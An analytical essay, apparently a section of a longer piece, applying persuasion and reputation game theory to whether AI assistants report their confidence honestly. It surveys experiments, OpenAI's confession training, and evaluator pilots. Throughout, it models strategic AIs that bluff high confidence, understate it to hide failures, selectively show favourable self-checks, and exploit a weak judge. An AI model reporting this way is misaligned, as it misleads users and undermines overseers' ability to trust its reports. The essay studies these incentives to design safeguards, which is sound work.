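Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego tested the model on 384 students at New York University, and the design and results here come from their 2019 working paper. A computer drew a ball at random from an urn holding two blue balls and one red one. The receiver won $2 for guessing the ball's colour, and the sender won $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first set how often each colour would produce the message "red", "blue" or "no message", and the receiver saw these settings. Except under full commitment, the sender then learned the ball's colour and could privately change the settings for that colour.

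The game had six versions. The announced settings applied with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, and messages were either verifiable or not. Each session used one version and lasted 25 paid rounds, with senders and receivers paired afresh each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, the game is close to the prosecutor's problem, and the sender's best rule is to report "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones.

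The researchers measured how informative the senders were by the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. A correlation of 0 means the messages were useless to such a receiver, and 1 means they revealed the colour every time.

| Messages | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
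| Verifiable, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment moved the results in the predicted direction under both rules, although the fall with verifiable messages was only about a quarter of the predicted size. At 80% commitment with unverifiable messages, the settings senders announced before learning the colour had an informativeness of 0.43, while the revised settings they chose after learning it had an informativeness of 0.02. With verifiable messages, informativeness rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Receivers also took commitment into account, responding strongly to the announced settings under full commitment and barely at all when those settings applied only 20% of the time.

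At full commitment, verifiable messages were more than twice as informative as unverifiable ones in the experiment, although the theory predicts no difference. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to senders they call *commitment-blind*, who behaved as if they were free even when they were bound. With unverifiable messages, these senders announced that they would report "red" whatever the colour, so a rational receiver had no reason to listen. With verifiable messages, they announced that they would reveal every red ball, so the receiver could always work out the colour. At 80% commitment, these strategies made up 30% of those observed with unverifiable messages and 33% with verifiable ones. A statistical model that allowed for different types of sender and for random mistakes reproduced 70% to 80% of the gap at full commitment.

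An aversion to lying would not explain this pattern, because it would make senders more informative with unverifiable messages, but they were less informative than predicted. Receivers' mistakes don't explain much of it either. Given how receivers behaved, a sender with unverifiable messages would have earned the most at an informativeness of 0.60, well above the 0.34 observed.

Students guessing the colours of balls differ greatly from a trained language model, but such a model may well show something like commitment blindness. If training scores each conversation separately, it rewards "high" whenever that report gets the user to rely on the model in that conversation, but the score doesn't reflect how the habit erodes users' trust in the word. A model trained this way could fail to use a commitment that would benefit it. Designers also have a reason to prefer reports that are hard to fake,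 since these were more informative in the experiment at every level of commitment.

### What users can learn from the mix of reports

Users often cannot see how an AI arrives at its reports, but they or an auditor might see how often it gives each one. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask when this is enough to hold a sender, here the AI, to its reporting rule. They call a rule *credible* if the sender cannot gain by switching to another rule that produces the same overall mix of messages. A university that publishes its grade distribution cannot secretly give every student an A, but it could still give some A's to the wrong students.

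They prove that if the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, every rule is credible. The AI in the running example meets this condition because it earns 1 from reliance whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose it promises to mark 75% of its answers "high" and publishes the actual share. It can no longer mark everything "high" without being caught, and it would gain nothing by swapping the labels on some right and wrong answers. The same holds if it promises full honesty, which means marking 60% of its answers "high". An auditor could therefore hold this AI to honest reporting by capping the share of "high" labels at 60%, without finding out which answers are right.

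That conclusion depends on the AI's indifference, and a small change in payoffs can overturn it. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a used-car dealer earns the same from selling any car but values an unsold good car more than an unsold bad one. The dealer would secretly fail the good cars and pass an equal number of bad ones. Buyers expect this, so no car is sold. A company that charges for each attempt might have a similar incentive if wrong answers led to more paid attempts than right ones. In another example, a school gains more from placing good students than bad ones, so it has no reason to swap their grades. An AI that gives some weight to the user's success is like the school, and the published mix works better for such an AI.

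### What could bind an AI

A published specification of how a model should behave is the closest thing AI companies have to an announced rule. OpenAI reorganised its specification, the Model Spec, around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under one of these values, honesty and transparency, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to a Chinese news report citing Reuters (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026).

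In the model's terms, OpenAI has announced something close to full honesty and said that ρ is below 1. A user deciding whether to heed a report of "high" needs to know whether ρ is above 0.625, and she cannot learn that from the Spec. The Spec binds the company mainly through the risk of embarrassment, since outsiders can compare the AI's behaviour with the published text. This concern for reputation can partly replace commitment when users keep coming back. But OpenAI writes the Spec, trains its AI to follow it and can revise it.

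Training can act on the reports more directly. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one method. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, a *confession*, which lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI's researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line (quoted in Willison, 2026). A model that cheated can be rewarded for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating.

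This changes the model's payoff, but it is not commitment in the strict sense, because the model still chooses its report after it knows what it did. A sender rewarded only for accuracy has no bias, so even cheap talk can be fully informative. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. If that is a share of all test cases, as the wording suggests, the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted to nearly all of its violations.

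These results are encouraging, though OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. Most of the missed violations came from genuine confusion, so honest mistakes would remain. The method also tests whether a model admits to breaking instructions, which is different from reporting how likely an answer is to be right. If confessions did carry over to wrong answers, they would not have to be perfect. In the running example, if a model confessed to 62.5% of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, the user would be just willing to rely on its other answers.

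The larger gap is that users don't see the confession. A developer requests it with a system message, and the answer users read is still trained on all the usual rewards. If a company showed confessions to users, they would rely less on answers that came with an admission. The confession's reward would then stay separate from the answer's rewards only as long as the company didn't penalize confessions for that lost reliance. A company that makes money from users' reliance would have a reason to penalize them, or to leave confessions out of the product.

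Outside assessors could tell users whether a company keeps such promises. In autumn 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This pilot appears to be much more restrictive than the access Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors.

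The agreements differ in scope. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, as Apollo explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the test), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's review comes closest to the reliability reports discussed here. To answer the user's question in the running example, an assessor would need to sample wrong answers and count how many the model had marked "high".

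Assessors can reveal the AI's actual reporting rule, so that users know whether to believe the announced one, but they do not bind the AI to any rule. How much they can reveal depends on what they may publish. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which stops the company from withholding evidence without anyone noticing. The assessments are also short, and a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next.

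### Is truthfulness the harder problem?

One objection, raised in an online discussion of AI alignment, is that Bayesian persuasion misses the hard problem, which is getting the AI to report truthfully, because it assumes that the sender cannot lie. On this view, withholding information is easier to address, since developers choose the AI's reward and can penalise it for staying silent.

The running example supports part of this. The uncommitted AI reports "high" every time, so a penalty for silence would change nothing. A penalty for false reports would work if someone could check the answers. Since the AI gains 1 from getting the user to rely on a wrong answer, a developer who checks one answer in 20 would need a penalty of more than 20 for each wrong answer marked "high" that it catches. The AI would then report honestly without any commitment. The developer cannot penalize false reports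 about answers that no one can check, and these may be the answers for which the user most needs a reliability report.

But the objection is wrong about what persuasion models assume, which is only that the AI follows a rule the user knows. The committed AI is free to mark wrong answers "high", and its best rule does so 37.5% of the time. The objection also assumes that the developer is on the user's side. A company that collects what the AI earns does better with the partial rule than with full honesty, so it may not want to impose the penalty that would make the AI honest.

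Truthfulness would also not be enough. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) divides the usual commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows what evidence the sender gathers, the sender discloses all of it, and the sender cannot fabricate any. The paper drops the first two, so the sender privately runs a number of tests, which the receiver does not know, and discloses whichever results it likes. If the sender wants the same action in every state and can always run at least one test, there is an equilibrium in which it does as well as it would with full commitment.

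Suppose the AI in the running example has a self-check that passes every right answer and 23% of the wrong ones. The AI can always run the check once, and after each run it has a 50% chance of being able to run it again. It shows the user a pass if any run gives one, and a failure otherwise. Under this rule, 37.5% of the wrong answers pass at least once, so an answer shown with a pass has an 80% chance of being right. The user allows for the hidden attempts and relies on the answer, and the AI gets 0.75 while she gets 0.8. A naive user who assumed the AI had run the check only once would put the chance at 87%.

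This AI never lies and never stays silent, yet the user is no better off than she would be without it. To stop this, a developer would have to penalise the AI for showing only its best result, which requires a record of every check it ran. Arieli and Stewart's result is limited because it depends on the user refusing to rely on the AI when it shows her an unexpected kind of check. They also note that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, related work finds conditions in which the sender cannot do as well as with full commitment. The objection is probably right that truthful reporting is the harder problem when no one can check the answers. But even when the reports are truthful, the developer has to control which evidence the AI gathers and shows.

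## Allowing for repeated use and reputation

An AI that cannot commit itself to honest reporting may still report honestly so that its user keeps relying on it. Suppose the running example repeats without end, and the user learns after each task whether an answer she relied on was right. She relies on every "high" report until one of those answers turns out wrong, and from then on she does everything herself. When the AI's answer is wrong, it can earn 1 by reporting "high", but it earns nothing afterwards. If it reports "low", it earns nothing now and 0.6 on average from each later task. Let δ be the value to the AI of a payoff on the next task, relative to the same payoff now. The AI does at least as well by being honest if 0.6 × δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, so δ must be at least 0.625. The user then gets 0.92 per task, as she would under full disclosure.

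This works only because the tasks never end and because a wrong answer marked "high" proves that the AI lied. If both sides know which task is the last, the AI has nothing to lose on it and reports "high" regardless of the facts, so the user ignores that report. The AI then has nothing to lose on the task before it, and so on back to the first. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that reputation can still matter in such finite games if there is a small doubt about a player's payoffs. If the user thinks the AI might be honest by nature, a self-interested AI can gain by behaving like an honest one.

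The other condition fails whenever the AI is unsure of its answers. An AI that honestly reports an 85% chance of success will fail 15% of the time, and the user cannot tell whether such a failure means the AI lied.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues study a user who is unsure about both the AI's honesty and its ability. In their game, she faces two tasks in turn, each either easy or hard for the AI. The AI succeeds with probability 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones. An able AI finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. These values are from their experiments, and the theorems hold more generally. The AI sees whether the task is easy or hard and reports "high" or "low". The user then either delegates the task for a fee of 0.1 or does it herself at an effort cost of 0.5, so her reliance threshold is 0.6. She sees how the AI performs only if she delegates.

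An honest AI always reports what it sees, while a strategic AI chooses its reports to maximise its fees, which it collects whether or not it succeeds. The user starts with separate beliefs about whether the AI is honest and whether it is able, and a single report can raise one and lower the other. A "low" report suggests that the AI is less able, since less able AIs face more hard tasks, but also that it is honest, since strategic AIs have more reason to report "high".

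On the last task, a strategic AI has no future to protect, so if the user heeds "high" reports at all, it reports "high" every time. Whether she should heed them depends on what Arghal and colleagues call the *trust index*:

trust index = P(the task is easy) ÷ P(the task is hard and the AI is strategic)

The index gives the odds that a "high" report comes from an easy task rather than a *bluff*, which is a "high" report on a hard task. If her two beliefs are independent, as they are at the start, the index equals [*a*/(1 − *a*)]/(1 − *h*), where *a* is the share of tasks she expects to be easy and *h* is her belief that the AI is honest. For the success rate after a "high" report to reach 0.6, such reports must come from easy tasks at least (0.6 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.6) = 1.8 times as often as from hard ones, so she delegates after a "high" report if the index is at least 1.8.

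Suppose a user gives the AI an even chance of being honest and an even chance of being able. She expects half the tasks to be easy, and the index is 1/0.5 = 2. Of 100 tasks, the AI marks 75 "high", of which 50 are easy and 25 are hard tasks on which a strategic AI bluffs. The AI succeeds on 61.7% of the tasks marked "high", so she delegates them. If she instead gives it a 0.4 chance of being honest, there are 30 bluffs, the index falls to 1.67 and the success rate falls to 58.8%. She then does every task herself, and the strategic AI gains nothing.

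### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium on the first task either, even though the AI has a second fee to lose. Suppose the user expected even a strategic AI to report honestly. She would take every "high" report as proof that the task was easy. If the AI then failed, she would assume this was one of the 15% of easy tasks that go wrong, because no other explanation would fit her expectation. The AI would therefore lose nothing by bluffing, so it would bluff.

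With both beliefs at 0.5, the AI would lose fees by truthfully reporting "low". If she believed all reports, a "high" would raise her belief that the AI is able from 0.5 to 0.8, and the trust index to 4.25 whatever the outcome. A "low" would reduce that belief to 0.2 and the index to 0.94, too low for her to delegate the second task. An AI with a hard first task would therefore earn both fees by bluffing and neither by telling the truth.

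The proof assumes that the two sides do not settle on an equilibrium for the last task if another equilibrium would be better for both. Without this assumption, truthful reporting is still possible on the first task, but only when both reports give the strategic AI exactly the same payoff.

### How reputation limits bluffing

Since the user cannot expect honesty, when the AI fails after a "high" report, she treats the report as a possible bluff. How much this harms the AI depends on whether she still trusts it after the failure. Arghal and colleagues call a reputation *robust* if it survives a failure, *fragile* if it survives a success but not a failure, and *exposed* if it survives neither. The table gives an example of each, with the trust index calculated assuming that strategic AIs bluff on every hard task.

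| Reputation | Belief that the AI is honest | Belief that it is able | Index at the start | After "high" and a success | After "high" and a failure | A strategic AI bluffs on every hard first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.90 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 2.06 | Always |
| Fragile | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.22 | 0.76 | If the first fee is worth more than 85% of the second |
| Exposed | 0.85 | 0.025 | 1.83 | 1.46 | 0.34 | If the first fee is worth more than the second |

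A strategic AI with a robust reputation always bluffs, because the user is so confident of its honesty that she blames a failure on bad luck and still delegates the next task.

Exposed reputations are rare. In the example, the user thinks the AI almost certainly isn't very capable, so she expects an honest AI to report "high" on only about a fifth of tasks. A "high" report by itself lowers her belief in the AI's honesty from 0.85 to 0.55, and one success does not restore enough trust.

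When the AI's reputation is fragile, a bluff earns the first fee but fails with probability 0.85, and a failure loses the second fee, so the threshold of impatience is 85%. An AI that values the two fees equally is above this threshold and bluffs on every hard task. Reputation restrains the AI only if the second fee is worth more than the first, for instance because it represents a long series of later tasks, as Arghal and colleagues suggest.

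Even a patient AI still bluffs some of the time in equilibrium. If it never bluffed, the user would read failures as bad luck, and bluffing would again do no harm to its reputation. If it always bluffed, a "low" report would prove that an AI was honest and win the user's trust for the next task, so a patient strategic AI would prefer to report "low". With both beliefs at 0.5, a patient AI bluffs on about 65% of hard tasks. A "low" report then raises the user's belief in its honesty from 0.5 to 0.74 but lowers the share of tasks she expects to be easy from 50% to 32%. This puts the index at exactly 1.8, so she is indifferent about delegating the next task marked "high".

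The user delegates the task just often enough to make the AI indifferent too. If the second fee is worth three times the first, she delegates it 48% of the time. If the AI becomes still more patient, she delegates less often after a "low" report, but the AI bluffs just as often as before. How often it bluffs depends on her beliefs, and ranges from 14% to 93% across the nine fragile combinations that Arghal and colleagues examined.

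The effect on the user is easiest to see on the first task. If both beliefs are 0.5 and match the AIs she might face, she gets 0.5 by working alone and would get 0.625 if every AI were honest. She gets 0.513 if strategic AIs always bluff and 0.552 if they bluff 65% of the time. Concern for reputation thus raises her share of the possible gain from 10% to 42%.

A more capable AI may have less reason to hold back. If the user thinks the AI has a 50% chance of being able, its reputation becomes robust once she thinks it has an 88% chance of being honest. If she thinks it has a 90% chance of being able, its reputation is robust however little she trusts its honesty. She would delegate to such an AI after a failure even if she were sure it was strategic, because most of its tasks are easy.

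### Understated confidence

The user sees a result only if she delegates, so an AI that expects to fail can avoid being seen to fail by getting her to do the task herself. When reports have their ordinary meaning, this gives the AI a reason to be honest about hard tasks, since "low" is the true report on them. The AI never gains by reporting "low" on an easy task, because it would lose a fee it could probably earn without damaging its reputation.

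The game also has equilibria in which the user delegates after "low" and not after "high". Suppose she thinks the AI is honest with probability 0.3 and able with probability 0.7, and the second fee is worth three times the first. In one equilibrium, a strategic AI marks every easy task "low" and 58% of hard tasks "high". Across honest and strategic AIs, the AI would succeed at 61% of tasks marked "low" and 53% of tasks marked "high", so the user is right to delegate only those marked "low". The strategic AI sometimes marks a hard task "high" because the user will then do it herself and never see the AI fail at it.

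Arghal and colleagues prove that understatement occurs only together with some overstatement, and only if the user thinks the AI is more likely to be strategic than honest. Honest AIs report "high" on easy tasks, so strategic AIs have to outnumber them to reverse what the word implies. The same beliefs also allow an equilibrium in which the reports keep their ordinary meaning. This second equilibrium seems a better guide to real assistants, whose users already know what "high confidence" means in English.

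An AI rewarded only for its reputation might understate its confidence even without such a reversal. Arghal and colleagues describe a model by Fanny Camara and Nicolas Dupuis in which an expert has no fee to lose. Advising against action reduces what the audience learns about the expert, so the expert misreports in favor of inaction, and a better initial reputation can make the advice less credible. In the Confidence Game, the prospect of losing the fee discourages this kind of caution.

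### Reputations that help and reputations that harm

Economists have long known that reputation can support honest advice for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models one party deciding whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. The Confidence Game has the same tension, but a single failure is weaker evidence about the AI's honesty because the user is also unsure of its ability.

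Reputation can also make good advisers worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a long-lived player whose wish to look good destroys all the gains from trade. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, presents the model using a mechanic who serves one motorist after another. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains *u* from the right repair and loses a larger amount, *w*, from the wrong one. A good mechanic shares the motorist's payoffs, while a bad one always replaces the engine. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made but not which ones the cars needed.

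After enough engine replacements in a row, motorists will suspect the mechanic and stay away. Just before that point, a good mechanic who finds that a car needs a new engine has a reason to do a tune-up instead, since only a good mechanic would ever do one. The motorist foresees this and does not hire him. Motorists therefore stay away one replacement earlier, and the same argument applies there.

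If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, they never hire a sufficiently patient one who might be bad, however small the chance. He is sufficiently patient if δ > (*u* + *w*)/(2*u* + *w*), which is 0.75 when *u* is 1 and *w* is 2. If motorists don't always hire a mechanic they know to be good, they may occasionally hire one who might be bad, but his payoff still approaches zero as he becomes more patient.

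The counterpart for an AI would be hedging a right answer to show that it is not the kind of AI that reports "high" every time. This cannot happen in the Confidence Game, where honest AIs report truthfully by assumption and never try to look honest. Wolitzky describes later work by Ely, Fudenberg and Levine that adds mechanics who are unconditionally reliable in this way. Such mechanics remove the problem if they are common enough. With *u* = 1 and *w* = 2, more than a third of all mechanics is enough. A small number does not help, because a good mechanic still needs to distinguish himself from the bad ones.

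The effect of repeat business also depends on why customers return. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts* studied vehicle emission inspections in California, where firms can skew their reports to increase demand for their services. Consumers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed them than to one that had failed them. That gives firms a strong reason to pass cars, but not necessarily to inspect them accurately. If an AI's users prefer answers that sound certain, repeat business could likewise encourage exaggerated reports of reliability.

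### What the result depends on

Arghal and colleagues' game ends after two tasks. Over a longer horizon, reputation can benefit the AI more, though not necessarily the user. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) study a version of the prosecutor's problem that repeats forever and in which the receiver always learns the true state afterwards. She thinks the sender may be a type that follows a fixed reporting rule, which can include some lies. If that rule is close to the one the sender would choose if it could commit to a rule, a very patient sender earns nearly as much as it would with that ability.

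If this carries over to the running example, where only the user's threshold differs, the AI earns about 0.75 and the user about 0.8. So reputation can replace commitment and still leave her with no gain from using the AI. She does better, earning 0.92, in the simple repeated version at the start of this section, where she knows the AI's motives and one bad answer ends her trust. Mathevet and colleagues also find that a sender with a very high reputation lies whenever that helps it and still keeps the receiver's trust, much like an AI with a robust reputation in the Confidence Game.

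Reputational incentives may last longer if the AI can change. Wolitzky discusses a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which a competent firm chooses whether to make an effort and an inept one never does. If the firm's type is permanent, there is no equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes an effort, because a long run of good results would make its reputation so secure that it could stop trying. If a new type occasionally replaces the old one, consumers never become certain of the firm's type, and the competent firm can have a lasting reason to make an effort. Regular updates might similarly keep an AI's reputation from becoming too secure, provided users know that a new version may be less honest than the last. Mailath and Samuelson's model concerns effort, not honesty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

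Another strong assumption is that the user is short-sighted. She never delegates in order to learn about the AI, even when she would expect to lose little by doing so. Suppose she believes with probability 0.4 that the AI is honest. Delegating a first task marked "high" would lose her 0.0125 on average compared with doing it herself, but a success would raise the trust index to 2.7, and she could then profit from the report on the second task. Even if a strategic AI always bluffs, the chance to learn is worth about 0.032 to her, so a user who looked one task ahead would delegate. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses in their model can also be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A patient user would probably get more from the AI, although the last-task problem would remain.

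Paying the AI for delegation alone, whether or not it succeeds, matters more. If the AI received its fee of 0.1 only when it succeeded, a bluff on a hard task would still earn 0.015 on average, so an AI with a robust reputation would still bluff. If it also had to pay the user 0.02 for each failure, a bluff would lose 0.002 on average, while a truthful "high" on an easy task would earn 0.082. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium on both tasks, whatever the AI's reputation, because the user could believe every "high" report. This works only if the provider accepts liability for failures and the user can prove them.

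Showing the user how the AI would have done on the tasks she keeps would not stop it from bluffing, though it would remove the reason to understate confidence in order to hide a failure. When reports have their ordinary meaning, every "low" comes from a hard task, and honest and strategic AIs succeed equally often on hard tasks, so she could not use the extra results to work out which kind of AI she has. In other settings, the user's own behaviour may affect how much she can learn from a result. *Reputation without a Control Group* (2026) describes a model by Lukyanov and Vlasova in which an expert's reputation affects how much effort the recipient puts into carrying out the advice, and so how informative the outcome is.

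To detect a bluff, the user needs to know what the AI knew when it made its report. Someone with access to the AI's internal estimates could check this, though checking would take resources. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, analyse a comparable problem in which a funder can pay to find out whether an agency has diverted its money. In the equilibrium they construct, the funder audits agencies with intermediate reputations. After an agency passes its first inspection, occasional audits keep it doing the work, but a strategic agency still diverts any advance that the funder does not audit. By analogy, checks on an AI's estimates would have to cover the reports on which it has an incentive to bluff, and the AI should not be able to tell which reports will go unchecked.

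## Estimating how much the user can gain from the AI's advice

In the running example, the AI's advice is worth at most 0.12 per answer to the user, the difference between what she gets under full disclosure and what she gets by doing every task herself. If she knows the AI's reporting rule, the advice is never worth less than 0, because she can ignore the reports.

### The obedience constraint

Treat each report as a recommendation, either "rely" or "do it yourself". The *obedience constraint* is the condition that each recommendation be worth following for a user who knows how the AI produces it. Suppose the AI recommends "rely" on a share *x* of its right answers and a share *y* of its wrong ones. Compared with doing the task herself, the user gains 0.2 by relying on a right answer and loses 0.8 by relying on a wrong one. "Rely" is worth following if

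0.2 × 0.6*x* ≥ 0.8 × 0.4*y*, that is, if *y* ≤ 0.375*x*.

So if the AI says "rely" for every right answer, it can say it for at most 37.5% of the wrong ones. The advice "do it yourself" has its own constraint, but in this example any rule that meets the first constraint also meets the second.

If she follows the recommendations, her payoff is 0.8 + 0.12*x* − 0.32*y*. The last two terms are the two sides of the constraint, so her gain is the amount by which 0.12*x* exceeds 0.32*y*. Under the AI's best rule the two are equal, so she gains nothing from the advice.

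The user enforces the constraint by judging the AI's advice for herself. If the AI recommended "rely" for half of its wrong answers, a Bayesian user would stop listening and get 0.8. A naive user would keep following the advice and get 0.76, or 0.6 if the AI told her to rely every time.

### One message about many decisions

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies whether the user can gain from a self-interested AI when one message informs several decisions. In the model, the user guesses a string of *n* bits and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the string, commits to a signalling rule, and wants the user to guess 1 as often as possible. For example, each bit could represent whether one answer in a batch is right, and guessing 1 would mean relying on that answer. Wrong guesses of 0 and 1 are equally bad for the user, so her threshold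 for guessing 1 is a probability of 0.5.

The proof starts with a trade-off. For each bit, count one point if the guess is correct and another if the guess is 1. The total is at most 2 when the bit is 1, and exactly 1 when the bit is 0. If *P* is the expected number of 1s in the string, then on average

user's score + guesses of 1 ≤ *n* + *P*.

The more guesses of 1 the AI obtains, the lower the limit on the user's score. Showing that the AI can always obtain a good number of them is therefore enough to establish an upper limit on her score.

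Yachbes and Tardos show this with a simple scheme. The AI draws a second string at random from the prior and shows the user both strings without telling her which is real. If they differ, she considers each equally likely. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, the real bit is 1 with probability at least 0.5, so she is willing to guess 1. If a bit has prior probability *p* of being 1, she guesses 1 with probability 2*p* − *p*². The obedience constraint for that bit alone would allow at most 2*p*, or 1 if *p* is above 0.5. Her probability of guessing 1 is always at least halfway from *p* to that limit. For the prosecutor's defendant, *p* is 0.3, so the probability is 0.51 and the limit is 0.6.

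The AI's best rule does at least as well as this scheme. Let *R*₀ be the score the user would expect from her prior alone. Putting the inequalities together gives

user's score ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

When the AI does what is best for itself, the user still makes at least half the mistakes she would have made without it. She can get half the bits right by guessing, so *R*₀ is at least *n*/2 and her score with the AI is at most 3/2 times *R*₀.

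3/2 is an upper bound and does not guarantee her any gain. The lower bound is *R*₀, because a rational user can ignore the message and guess from her prior.

The user's score stays at its floor, *R*₀, when the bits are independent. The AI can then apply the prosecutor's method to each bit separately and reach the limit on every one, which is the most the trade-off allows. A little dependence between the bits doesn't help her much. For example, if every string is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, her score is at most 10% above *R*₀.

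Stronger correlation between the bits can help the user more, because a message that raises her belief about one bit also tells her something about the others. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six possible strings of six bits. The user expects 3.1 correct guesses from her prior alone. The AI could get 5.8 guesses of 1 from her if the bits were independent, but with these correlations it can get only 5, using the following rule.

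| Guess the AI recommends | Strings that lead to it, with probabilities | Correct guesses for each string |
|---|---|---|
| 100111 | 100101 (0.1), 100110 (0.1) | 5, 5 |
| 011111 | 001000 (0.2), 010111 (0.2) | 2, 5 |
| 111011 | 100011 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 4 |
| 111111 | 010111 (0.1), 111000 (0.1) | 4, 3 |

The user averages 3.9 correct guesses, so the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26. Her gain of 0.8 equals the AI's shortfall from 5.8.

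But the AI gains nothing by choosing this rule over silence. Five of the six bits are 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so if the AI says nothing and she breaks ties in its favour, she guesses 1 on those five. The AI then gets its 5 guesses, and she stays at 3.1. Yachbes and Tardos define their ratio by the user's best outcome among all rules that are optimal for the AI, so both 39/31 and 3/2 assume that the AI breaks its own ties in her favour. The true maximum lies between these two numbers, but Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open.

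### Several assistants

Consulting a second AI doesn't necessarily help a user if that AI also earns from her reliance. If the first AI uses its best rule and the second stays silent, each earns 0.75. This is the most that either could earn from a Bayesian user, whatever the two reported, so neither has a reason to change what it does.

A rival AI with the opposite interest can eliminate almost all of the first AI's payoff. Suppose the rival earns 1 whenever the user does the task herself, perhaps because its owner sells tools for manual work. Both AIs know whether the answer is right, and each commits to a reporting rule. If the first AI marks 37.5% of wrong answers "high", that report puts her belief that the answer is right at exactly her threshold of 0.8. The rival can then vouch for a random 1% of the right answers and stay silent about everything else. Its silence lowers her belief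 after "high" to 0.798, just below the threshold, so she does almost every task herself and the first AI's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.006.

The first AI would do better to disclose everything and earn 0.6. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every equilibrium of such a contest reveals the state when there are two states, two actions, and at least two senders that prefer different actions. Either sender can secure its full-disclosure payoff by disclosing everything, and their payoffs add up to a constant, so neither can get more than that in equilibrium. If any doubt about the state remained, one of them could exploit it. With the state revealed, the user in the running example would get 0.92.

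Few AI companies want exactly the opposite of what a competitor wants. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) allow the AIs' interests to overlap with each other's and with the user's. Adding a constant to some weighted sum of the AIs' payoffs, with no negative weights, must give a value within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state of the world. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI's payoff reflects how well the patient does but also favours its sponsor's drug. One company's sale is another's loss, so these biases cancel out when the payoffs are averaged, and the average matches the doctor's goal.

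If the condition holds and a perfectly aligned AI could tell the user her best action, then in every equilibrium her payoff is at most 2ε below what that AI would give her. If one of the AIs in an equilibrium switched to the perfectly aligned AI's reporting rule, the user would take her best action, whichever AI switched. No AI gains from switching in equilibrium, so the weighted sum of their payoffs would not rise either. Because that sum tracks the user's payoff, she could gain at most 2ε from the switch.

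The two opposed AIs in the running example fail this condition because the user's payoff depends on whether the answer is right and theirs do not. If each AI also put some weight on her payoff, however small, their opposite biases would cancel and the condition would hold exactly. It would fail if all the AIs gained from more reliance than is good for her, because non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that all the AIs share. This may well be true of assistants that all earn from usage.

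Collina and colleagues tested how easily a group of models meets the condition. A language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios using a prompt that represented the user, and again using 100 rephrased prompts that represented imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. When the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%. Weighted combinations of nine language models' survey answers also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did. These tests support the idea that differently flawed models can jointly represent a user's values. However, rephrasing a prompt probably produces errors in different directions, whereas a shared business model pushes every provider in the same direction.

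The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs, in which the user picks the AI whose reporting rule is best for her. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and in most cases adding a second AI raised it considerably.

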